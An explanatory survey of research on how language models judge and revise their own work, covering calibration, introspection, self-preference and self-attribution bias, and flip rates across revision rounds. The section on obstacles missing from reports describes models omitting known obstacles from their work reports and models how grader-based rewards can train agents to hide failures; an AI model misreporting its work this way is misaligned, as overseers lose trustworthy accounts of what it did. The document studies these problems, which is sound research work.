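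The researchers also gave feedback on half of the items. Models handled those items well and had trouble with the others. This result fits a detection bottleneck, but it would also occur if the models were good at finding faults and had no way to guess what else was on the list.

Mathematics is a better test because the question itself determines what counts as a right answer. Models mostly improved no more in mathematics than in law, although they should have improved more if unknown criteria were the only problem. The leading models changed by between −1.2 and +2.5 points in science and mathematics, while Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law. So models probably miss faults even when the standard is clear. Some of the mathematics problems may have been too hard, though, and a model that correctly suspects its answer is wrong still can't fix it without a better idea.

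All 34 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better without guidance. The experiment with the complete checklist would be the most useful part to repeat.

### Errors that models do catch

Lee and colleagues found that self-refinement raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on RefineBench by only 0.8 points but effectively improved its answers on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. The model already solved many of the AIME problems on its first attempt. Based on the example with two kinds of error, we would expect self-refinement to succeed there, because a model that can usually solve a type of problem is more likely to fail through a slip than a misconception. However, the competition set has only 30 problems, so each extra correct answer adds more than three percentage points.

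Silver, Sun and colleagues tested detection more directly in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025). They had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. Another model then inserted an error, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division. The first model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it, without being asked to look for mistakes. Sometimes it corrected the error openly. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, calculated overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate, then wrote that the problem gave the rate as 1.2 and restarted the calculation.

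Recovery varied widely between models. On school mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 solved 96% of the problems normally and 89% after an inserted error. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 96% to 43%, and Command R7B, a small model, from 88% to 11%. R1 had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which may explain its advantage, but it was also by far the largest of the seven models. QwQ, the other model trained for reasoning, solved 66% of the problems when the altered opening was its own and 24% when it was another model's. Silver and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar style did not trigger QwQ's usual self-checking.

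These results show that some models can notice and repair errors without outside help. As Silver and colleagues acknowledge, though, the results probably overstate how well the same models find errors of their own making. An inserted error such as a misplaced decimal point stands out because it often contradicts the problem statement a few lines above and the model would seldom have written it, whereas a model's own mistake is one it found likely enough to write. For a fairer test, Silver and colleagues suggest inserting wrong steps to which the tested model already gives a high probability. A related method, planting faults in finished projects, avoids the separate problem that a grader may not know how many faults there are to find.

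### Stated confidence and signs of doubt inside the model

A self-score is something the model writes, and a model might hold information about its own uncertainty that never reaches the page. Researchers have several ways to look for it:

- Stated confidence is the number that a model gives when someone asks how sure it is.
- Token probabilities can serve as confidence figures too, for example if the model gives the answer "B" a probability of 0.62.
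- Consistency is the share of repeated answers that agree with one another.
- A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's activations, the numbers that its network computes while processing text. Researchers train it on answers that they have already marked right or wrong.

A model's confidence figures are well calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is different from discrimination, which is how well the figures separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help find its mistakes.

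Models' stated confidence tends to be too high. In Dai and Wang's experiment, the most common rating was 21 points too high for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 points too high for GPT-5.2. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) report in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* that probes and extra training generally give better estimates than prompting alone.

Yax and colleagues also investigated what such training teaches by training ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice factual question, whether they would get it right. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence followed their actual accuracy. In other subjects, it followed how strongly the model favoured one answer, whether or not that answer was right. Outside familiar subjects, then, the training mainly taught the models to report something a researcher could already have read from the probabilities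 of the answer letters.

Consistency can expose slips but not misconceptions, as in the table of 200 questions. Yax and colleagues therefore suggest that such training may not teach models to detect their confident errors in general. These errors are the most likely to survive a revision loop, because the model consistently gives the faulty passage a high score.

Token probabilities are also harder to interpret for longer work. The same correct paragraph can be phrased in hundreds of ways, each with a tiny probability, so the probability of a text depends on its wording as well as on whether its claims are true. A probe avoids this problem in principle, but it needs marked examples, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present somewhere in the network. The model may not use that information when it writes a score.

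Researchers disagree about whether models can report on their internal states at all. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the activation pattern for a known concept into a running model and tested whether the model detected it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes detected the insertion and named the concept correctly, though Lindsey described the ability as highly unreliable.

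In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set out two requirements for a convincing test of introspection. A model should not be able to pass by using clues in the input, and the result should differ from what we would expect if the model were merely doing the task. Low confidence on a question about an obscure medieval treaty fails the first requirement, because anyone who reads the question could guess that it is hard.

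Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment, and neither met the standard. In one, models had to predict labels derived from their own internal states, and classifiers that saw only the input text did equally well. In the other, models had to detect tampering with those states but couldn't reliably distinguish it from changes to the input. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated a year's worth of concept-insertion experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". He found that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection, but noted that outsiders can't directly examine the most promising models.

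Even reliable introspection of the kind Lindsey tested might not help a model much in scoring its own work. An inserted concept disturbs the network's normal working, but a confident mistake may not, and it may look much the same internally as a confident right answer.

### A model's estimate of its own ability

Models also misjudge their general capabilities. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, reported quick experiments in which recent models underestimated themselves. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and Haiku 5.5, one of its small models, gave themselves similar scores on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines many test results into one number. Access to the web and to self-testing tools barely changed the estimates. Most of the changes came when a model worked out how recent its training data was and inferred that it must be newer than it had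 assumed. Variengien suggests that models' views of themselves may come more from text about earlier AI systems than from their own experience of solving hard tasks in training.

Models underrate their abilities but overrate their answers, which is possible because the two judgements use different evidence. To estimate its general ability, a model needs a record of its past performance, and it has little or none. It can judge a single output by checking it against the task. A model could therefore be quite wrong about how it ranks among AI systems and still notice that a paragraph contradicts the one before. It could also rate itself below its true level and then give a faulty draft a score of 95.

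A model that rates its own ability low might also give its work lower scores. If the scores of all versions fell by the same amount, the comparison between revisions would not change. The low rating might do more harm when the model decides which tasks to attempt or when to ask for help, since those choices depend directly on its estimate of its ability.

### Obstacles missing from the report

Omissions are a different problem, because the agent has already encountered the fault before it writes its report. In November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with them, covers a test called "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle that stops the agent from completing its work. According to the card's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models performed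 much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

The word "known" means that the models left these obstacles out of their reports despite being aware of them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the increase appeared in two tests, with obstacles such as a missing file. The company also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. An instruction to mention obstacles can't supply information that a model lacks, so the reduction is fairly good evidence that the information was available. But the instructions might also have led the models to keep better track of problems as they worked, in which case part of the improvement came from detection or memory.

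The size of the increase is less clear. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) repeats a report by the technology site The New Stack that Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, but points out that the headline doesn't give the comparison. A doubling could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%, and a developer would respond very differently to each.

Training could produce such omissions without any intention to deceive, if the reward comes from a grader that reads the agent's final report. Suppose that an agent couldn't finish part of a task. A report that admits this gets 6 out of 10. A report that leaves it out gets 9 if the grader doesn't notice and 2 if it does. If the grader notices with probability $p$, the average grade for leaving it out is

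$$9(1-p) + 2p = 9 - 7p$$

This is more than 6 whenever $p$ is below 3/7, or about 43%. A grader that catches two in every five omissions would still train the agent to omit problems. If admissions earned 8 instead of 6, the threshold would fall to 1/7, or about 14%, so giving more credit for admitting a problem can work as well as catching more omissions. But an agent might then learn to report an obstacle instead of trying to get past it.

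Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-6.2, but it fits one commentator's impression. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user wanted. A more innocent explanation is that the models have learned to be brief. OpenAI advertises that both get better results with fewer output tokens, and a model that has learned brevity may drop a sentence about a missing file along with other details. To tell the explanations apart, OpenAI could compare how often the models omit obstacles with how often they omit equally minor facts that make them look good. Brevity should lead them to omit both at about the same rate, while training on well-graded reports should mainly lead them to omit the obstacles.

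Either way, the omission can affect the self-score. An agent that scores its work in the same conversation still has the error message in its input, but may give it as little weight in the score as it did in the report. A separate grader like Anthropic's has access to the message only if it receives the log of the run along with the finished work and the report.

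## Whether models favour their own work

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output by others. Measuring it requires knowing how good the outputs are, because a model that gives its own essay a 9 and another model's essay a 7 may be favouring itself or may have written the better essay. Early studies often didn't check quality and only compared the scores a model gave itself with the scores it gave others.

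In an experiment reported in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each picked sets of 20 story ingredients, such as a character or an event, from a list of 200. All ten then scored the sets without knowing which model had picked them. Seven gave their own sets a higher average score than the others' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the best, so the gap would be a misleading measure of how much Kimi favoured its own work.

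The raw comparison can also make a model appear to favour its own answers when it is underrating them. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B and preferred its own 52.3% of the time. A panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by the panel's standard Qwen had slightly underrated itself.

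### Questions with a known answer

A panel of models can also be biased. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions and a set of short programming tasks, all with answers that a program can check. Eleven judge models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The judges saw each pair in both orders and weren't told which model wrote each answer. If a judge chose a different answer each time, the result counted as a tie.

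The useful pairs are those in which exactly one answer is right. If a judge chooses its own answer and that answer is right, the self-preference is legitimate. If it chooses its own answer when only the other one is right, the self-preference is harmful. The harmful rate is

$$H = \frac{\text{pairs in which the judge chooses its own wrong answer}}{\text{pairs in which only the other answer is right}}$$

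Models that solved more problems were also better judges. The two abilities correlated at 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for code. Most of the strong models' self-preference was legitimate. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer from a pair of mathematics answers of which only one was right, that answer was right about 97% of the time.

However, strong models were also more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong and the other was right. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 86% of such mathematics comparisons, compared with 55% of all mathematics comparisons. The 86% is an unweighted average over seven opponents. Qwen chose its own wrong answer every time against five weaker models, which presumably seldom solved a problem that Qwen got wrong, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral Small.

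The third finding was that the harmful rate fell when the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. For Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, the rate fell from 71% to 56% when the judge reasoned step by step. A related model trained to reason at length had a rate of 35%, but it was judging its own answers, not Qwen2.5-32B's, so its rate is less directly comparable.

Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the panel did, while the model with 14 billion parameters did so only 2.1 points more often. This result and the seemingly opposite one about size can both be true because large models make fewer mistakes. Suppose a small model is wrong in 60 of 100 pairs with one right answer, and chooses its own answer in half of those 60. Its harmful rate is 50%, and it gets 30 undeserved wins. A large model that is wrong in 10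 pairs and chooses its own answer in 8 of them has a harmful rate of 80%, but only 8 undeserved wins. A developer can therefore trust the larger model's verdicts more in general, but has less reason to trust them when its answer is wrong.

### Another model's wrong answer

A judge can have a high harmful rate without favouring itself. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, and might choose the same mistake whoever had made it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. Any preference for the wrong answer that remains can't be self-preference, because the judge's own answer is no longer in the pair.

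For a question $x$ that the judge got wrong, let $p_{\text{own}}(x)$ be the probability that it votes for its own answer over a third model's right answer. Let $p_{\text{other}}(x)$ be the probability that it votes for another model's wrong answer over that same right answer. The part of the preference that depends on authorship is

$$\Delta(x) = p_{\text{own}}(x) - p_{\text{other}}(x)$$

The researchers average this difference over the questions that both models got wrong. A judge that votes for its own mistakes 60% of the time and for other models' mistakes 52% of the time has a self-preference of 8 percentage points. For essays and other work without a checkable answer, an answer counts as wrong if a panel of other models preferred the alternative.

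Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to 37,448 comparisons, reproducing the experiments of four earlier studies, including both by Chen's groups. On average, only 10.4% of the self-preference remained, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 33% to −5%, meaning it voted for other models' mistakes slightly more often than for its own.

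The average conceals large differences between models. On the multiple-choice questions, the larger Qwen2.5 models kept more of their self-preference:

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Excess over votes for another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
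| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

An excess like the one in the table could arise without favouritism, because some wrong answers are worse than others. A large model's mistakes may be subtle, and if the replacements are cruder, a fair judge would vote for them less often. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and again using only models of similar overall ability. The results were consistent with the main analysis, though less precise.

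The missing 90% makes little difference to someone relying on self-scores, because a judge that would favour a wrong answer from any author still favours its own and gives it a high score. The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy, since hiding the author can remove only the part of the error that depends on authorship. Reducing the rest requires a judge with more knowledge of the subject, or at least one that makes different mistakes.

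### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 20 models 100 everyday tasks with no single right answer, such as explaining how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every response from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two responses as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own responses with equally good ones by other models, judging each pair in both orders.

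The measure of bias is a difference between two rates:

$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{others}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{own}}$ is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own response in both orders. For $\rho_{\text{others}}$, the model compared pairs written entirely by others. The researchers designated one response in each pair as the target and counted how often the model chose it in both orders. This baseline is needed because order affects some models' choices much more than others', so those models seldom choose any response in both orders.

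LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, choosing its own response in 19.3% of pairs and the target in 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three were close to zero. The mean over all 20 is less than 2 points, so reporting only the average would have hidden these biases.

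Being good at picking the better response didn't remove the bias. Thirteen models could do so at least 80% of the time when the scores differed by 2.5 points or more. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three were in between. A model's bias also had no clear relationship to the quality of its own responses.

This is compatible with the finding that most self-preference disappears under a stricter baseline, because the two studies measure different things. Roytburg and colleagues looked at cases where a better answer was available and the judge had already failed to produce it. Much of the apparent bias there is a failure to recognise the better answer. Yang and colleagues looked at cases where neither answer was clearly better, so the judge's preferences could affect the outcome more. The 10.4% is also a share of what earlier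 methods had measured, averaged over models, and it sets no limit on the bias of any one model. The two studies broadly agree on capability, since the largest Qwen2.5 models kept a clear self-preference under the stricter baseline.

The exact figures from Yang and colleagues call for some caution. The two scoring models' scores for the same response differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two responses equal, so some pairs classified as equal probably weren't. Human experts also agreed with the equal-or-unequal classification in only 79.8% of cases, though these were deliberately difficult.

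The other problem is that the baseline can't completely remove the effect of general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, as the researchers intended it to. In pairs written by others, the target is as likely to be the shorter response as the longer one, so the taste averages out. But if the judge tends to write long answers, the same taste helps its own response in most comparisons. Some of what the study counts as self-preference may therefore be a taste that the model applies to all responses, whoever wrote them.

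A comparison of newer models has a similar ambiguity. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked the eight anonymous answers to each question. The researchers measured self-preference as the average rank the other seven models gave an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it.

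All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest difference, 2.94 places, and Qwen3.8-27B the smallest, 0.32. Part of the average difference arises because moving one answer up a ranking pushes others down. If each model moves its own answer up by $d$ places, it pushes the other seven down by an average of $d/7$, so the measured difference is $8d/7$. An average of 1.22 therefore corresponds to each model moving its own answer up by about 1.07 places.

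Ansari and colleagues also found that a model can score its own work harshly and still favour it. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Terra probably gave low scores to every model's answers, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have wrongly concluded that it underrated its own.

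Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so each model's rankings can only be compared with those of the other seven. A model presumably ranks answers by the same criteria it uses to write them. If it favours caution over completeness, it will write cautious answers and rank cautious answers highly, including its own. Only someone with medical knowledge can judge whether that preference is useful or harmful.

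### Familiar style, low perplexity and self-recognition

One explanation for self-preference is that models like text that is easy for them to predict. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model. For a text of $n$ tokens, where $p(t_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$ after reading the ones before it,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i)\right)$$

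If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the text's perplexity is 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, which chose tokens it considered likely. Wataoka and two co-authors argued in 2024 that judges favour low-perplexity text whoever wrote it. If so, self-preference is a side effect of familiarity, and a model should also favour text by other writers that resembles its own.

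Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the role of style by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. Before the rewriting, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own answers 18.7 percentage points more often than the panel did. When both answers were in an "attractive" style, the difference fell to 7.2 points. For Llama-3.1-70B, it fell from 3.3 points to 1.4. Rewriting changes a text's perplexity as well as its style, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They also found that judges gave more attention, the weight a network places on each part of its input, to their own answers. The extra attention could cause the preference, or both could result from familiarity.

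The experiment with story ingredients is a cleaner test of whether style matters. The models only selected sentences from a list, so no set had a particular model's phrasing. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, self-preference was effectively zero, at 0.003 points on the seven-point scale. The selections were still distinctive enough that a simple classifier could name the model that had made them 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

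That result leaves out two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which used just two adjacent scores for nearly all their ratings. With them included, the same analysis gave a self-preference of 0.18 points, which was no longer significant when the researchers allowed the effect to differ between judges. The evidence therefore favours style as a cause, though it covers only one unusual task.

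A third explanation is that models recognise their own work and reward it. Panickssery and two co-authors reported in 2024 that the models best at identifying their own summaries also favoured them most. This is a correlation, and familiarity could explain both the recognition and the preference. When Ansari and colleagues put the author's name on every answer, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions. If a failure to recognise their own answers had been limiting the models' self-preference, the names should have increased it. But the models may already have recognised their answers by style, or may not have known which name was theirs.

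In a revision loop, the same model usually writes every version, so a constant bonus for familiar writing would cancel out when the model compares two drafts, unless a person had edited one of them. If an editor replaces three paragraphs with better ones, for example, the model may find them less familiar, score the edited version lower, and then revise the new paragraphs back towards its own style. None of these experiments tested drafts written partly by a person and partly by a model, although such drafts are common.

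### Moving the same output

In all these experiments, the judge compares different pieces of work. Another approach keeps the work the same and changes only where it appears in the conversation. A model's input is divided into turns, some from the user and some from the model. A developer who wants a score can paste the work into a user's turn in a new conversation, or ask for the score in the conversation where the model wrote it. If the model rates the work more favourably in the original conversation, it has self-attribution bias.

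Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-Attribution Bias* using SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. A model received a problem and the relevant code, then wrote a patch (a set of code changes) to fix the problem. The project's tests determined whether the patch worked. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that faulty patches would be plausible and reasonably common.

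The model then rated the correctness of its patch under three arrangements. In the fresh-context arrangement, the patch appeared in a user's turn in a new conversation. In the previous-turn arrangement, the patch was the model's own last message, and the user asked for a rating. In the same-turn arrangement, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response.

| Where the patch appeared | AUROC | Pairs in which the faulty patch scored higher |
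|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Model's previous turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

The last column follows from the definition of AUROC and counts each tie as half an error. In a fresh context, the model almost always rated a working patch higher than a faulty one. It made about eleven times as many errors when it rated a patch in the same response that contained the patch.

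The ratings rose mostly for faulty patches, which is worse for revision than a general rise would be. Suppose that in a fresh context a faulty patch scores 3 and a working one scores 9. Fixing the patch raises the score by 6 points, and breaking it lowers the score by 6. If self-attribution lifts the faulty patch to 6 and leaves the working one at 9, both changes shrink to 3 points, and grader noise can more easily hide them.

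Telling the model who wrote the patch had much less effect than moving it. In a companion experiment, Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate the risk of flawed code. They presented the same patch as the model's own work, as another model's work, or without naming an author. The average ratings were typically within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale.

Chae and colleagues found a clearer effect of labels. They showed judges the same story ingredients labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". The "your own selection" label raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, regardless of the selection's actual source. Six of the ten judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. When the judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised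 the overall score by only 0.20 points and lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

These results differ less than they appear to. A shift of 0.20 points on a ten-point scale would fit within the half-point range that Khullar and colleagues described as small. The tests with labels could detect a shift of that size because they used thousands of gradings. A label also seems likely to matter more for originality, which is a matter of opinion, than for security flaws that a judge can point to. Removing the words "your draft" from a scoring prompt may remove a small bias, but the larger bias will remain if the draft is still in the model's own turn.

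Researchers don't know why the patch's position in the conversation matters so much. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to behave as coherent agents may distort their evaluations. In the text that models learn from, an assistant seldom presents a solution and then calls it wrong, so a high rating may be the more natural continuation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect was much weaker when another model had written the patch in the model's turn. The model seems to respond to something in its own patch as well as to the patch's position.

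### Whether reasoning reduces the bias

Evidence is mixed on whether giving a model more time to think reduces its bias towards its own work. When Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating flawed code, its self-attribution bias didn't consistently change. Roytburg and colleagues rechecked the reductions in self-preference that Chen, Wei and colleagues had reported, subtracting the votes that each judge gave to other models' wrong answers. By this measure, step-by-step reasoning reduced Llama-3.3-70B's self-preference on factual questions from 23 points to 10, but raised Qwen2.5-14B's on mathematics from −3 to 18.

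Reasoning probably helps a judge catch slips, but when the judge has a misconception, reasoning may only reinforce the wrong answer. That would explain why the direction of the effect depends on the model and the subject, though none of these studies separated the judges' slips from their misconceptions.

Having a model judge responses on separate criteria may reduce its bias towards its own work more than having it reason step by step. Yang and colleagues had four strongly self-preferring models choose the better of two responses separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning sometimes increased it slightly. A judge can still favour its own style on all five criteria, and the method needs two responses to compare, so it doesn't directly improve a single score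 out of ten.

### Testing a grader on its own work

Before using a model as a grader, developers usually test it on stored examples for which they know the right verdicts. People or other models typically wrote these examples. Researchers call this off-policy testing, because the grader did not produce what it is grading. In an on-policy test, the model grades work it has just produced, as it does in a revision loop.

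Khullar and colleagues found that fixed examples made self-grading look much better than it was. When the patches came from another model, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn arrangements. With the model's own patches, it was 0.89 and 0.92 respectively, as shown in the table. A developer who tested the prompts only on another model's patches would have seen no reason to avoid asking for the score in the same response.

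The paper is inconsistent about which model graded the patches in this comparison. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, but a figure caption indicates that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both rated GPT-5's patches. If the caption is right, some of the gap may come from differences between the two graders. The general pattern has other support, though. When ten models rated their own and one another's patches, the increases were concentrated where models rated their own.

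Even a modest difference between how a model scores its own work and how it scores others' work can make a pass mark unreliable. In a made-up example, a developer tests a model's grading on 100 working and 100 faulty patches by other authors, and sets the pass mark at 8 out of 10. In the revision loop, the same model grades 100 working and 100 faulty patches of its own.

| | Working patches that pass | Faulty patches that pass | Share of passing patches that work |
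|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples by other authors | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| The model's own new patches | 96 | 20 | 83% |

The developer expects one approved patch in twenty to be faulty, but about one in six is. The developer could not detect this from the stored test. Raising the pass mark would catch more faulty patches, but the developer would need results from the model's own work to know how far to raise it.

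A second weakness of fixed examples is that they may contain too many of the faults that the grader is good at finding, even if every example appears in a fresh context. The grader tends to spot other authors' mistakes more easily than its own, as with the errors that Silver and colleagues inserted. Using the model's own past outputs would help, but they would need replacing after each update, because a new version may make different mistakes.

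For a realistic test, evaluators can have the model do the task, ask for the score exactly as the finished system will, and compare that score with an expert's judgment or with whether the work passes tests. Scoring the work again in a fresh context shows how much of the error comes from the conversation. Fresh-context scoring takes more compute, since the model has to reread the material instead of reusing what it has already processed, but it brought the AUROC back to 0.99 in the experiment with patches.

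Those patches were a favourable case, because the grader could nearly always tell working code from faulty code when it saw the patch in a new conversation. The judges in the experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues also didn't see the original conversation or who had written each answer, yet when the strongest judge's own mathematics answer was wrong, it still chose that answer most of the time.

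## How quality changes from one revision to the next

An AI system's score of its own work should rise only when a revision improves the work, so judging whether the scores are reliable requires knowing how often revisions help. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with right or wrong answers, because changes in quality are easy to count in those tasks. Researchers call revision without outside feedback "intrinsic self-correction" and have disagreed for years about whether it works.

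### Four possible outcomes

When a model revises a right answer, the answer can stay right or turn wrong, which is a harmful flip. When it revises a wrong answer, the answer can turn right, which is a helpful flip, or stay wrong. The harm rate $h$ is the share of right answers that revision turns wrong, and the recovery rate $b$ is the share of wrong answers that it turns right. If a share $P$ of the answers was right before the revision, accuracy changes by

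$$\Delta P = (1-P)\,b - P\,h$$

Revision helps only if $b/h$ is greater than $P/(1-P)$, where $b$ is the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers that revision corrects), $h$ is the harm rate (the share of right answers that it makes wrong), and $P$ is the share of answers that were right before revision. A model that gets half of its answers right needs a recovery rate higher than its harm rate. A model that gets 90% right needs a recovery rate more than nine times its harm rate, because it starts with nine right answers for every wrong one.

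Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured the effect of one revision round on 29 models whose weights are public. The tasks were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics) and Corr2Cause (whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Most models did all three, which gave 82 combinations of model and task. These six show the range:

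| Model | Task | Right before | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 3.3% | 40.1% | +11.2 |
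| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 3.4% | 26.5% | +7.3 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the smaller one changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones. The smaller model's accuracy still rose 25.5 points, while the larger model's fell 1.1, because the smaller model started with so few right answers. Across the study, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

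The GSM8K gains are somewhat suspect, because many of the starting scores are implausibly low. Qwen2.5-72B got 40.9% of the problems right on its first attempt in Zhang's study, but *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured 95.7% for the same model. Zhang marked an answer wrong if the marking program couldn't read it, and at least one of the GSM8K runs allowed only 256 tokens per response. Some of the changes from wrong to right on this task probably fixed answers that were cut short or badly formatted, rather than errors in reasoning.

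### Accuracy over many rounds

One round's flip rates also suggest what further rounds will do. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the same research group worked this out. Let $a$ be the chance that a right answer stays right, which is one minus the harm rate, and let $b$ be the recovery rate as before. An answer that is right after round $t$ was either right already and survived, or wrong and repaired, so

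$$P_t = P_{t-1}\,a + (1-P_{t-1})\,b$$

Accuracy stops changing when $P_t = P_{t-1}$. Calling that value $P^*$ and solving for it gives

$$P^* = \frac{b}{1-a+b}$$

Subtracting $P^*$ from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance from the limit by $a-b$:

$$P_t - P^* = (a-b)(P_{t-1}-P^*), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P_t = P^* - (a-b)^t\,(P^*-P_0)$$

Suppose a model starts with 70% of its answers right, and in each round keeps 95% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy approaches $0.20/0.25$, or 80%, closing a quarter of the remaining gap each round.

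| Round | Broken, share of all answers | Repaired, share of all answers | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 6.0% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 5.5% | 74.4% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 79.4% |
| Limit | 4.0% | 4.0% | 80.0% |

Accuracy levels off while the model is still changing its answers, so accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that the model had settled. Once accuracy has leveled off, 4% of all answers change from right to wrong in each round, and another 4% change from wrong to right. On average, a right answer stays right for 20 rounds and a wrong one stays wrong for five, so a fifth of the answers are wrong at any moment, although which ones are wrong keeps changing.

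A model with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ also has steady accuracy, in this case because it never changes a right answer or repairs a wrong one. Its accuracy stays at 70% from the start, and the same 30% of its answers are wrong in every round.

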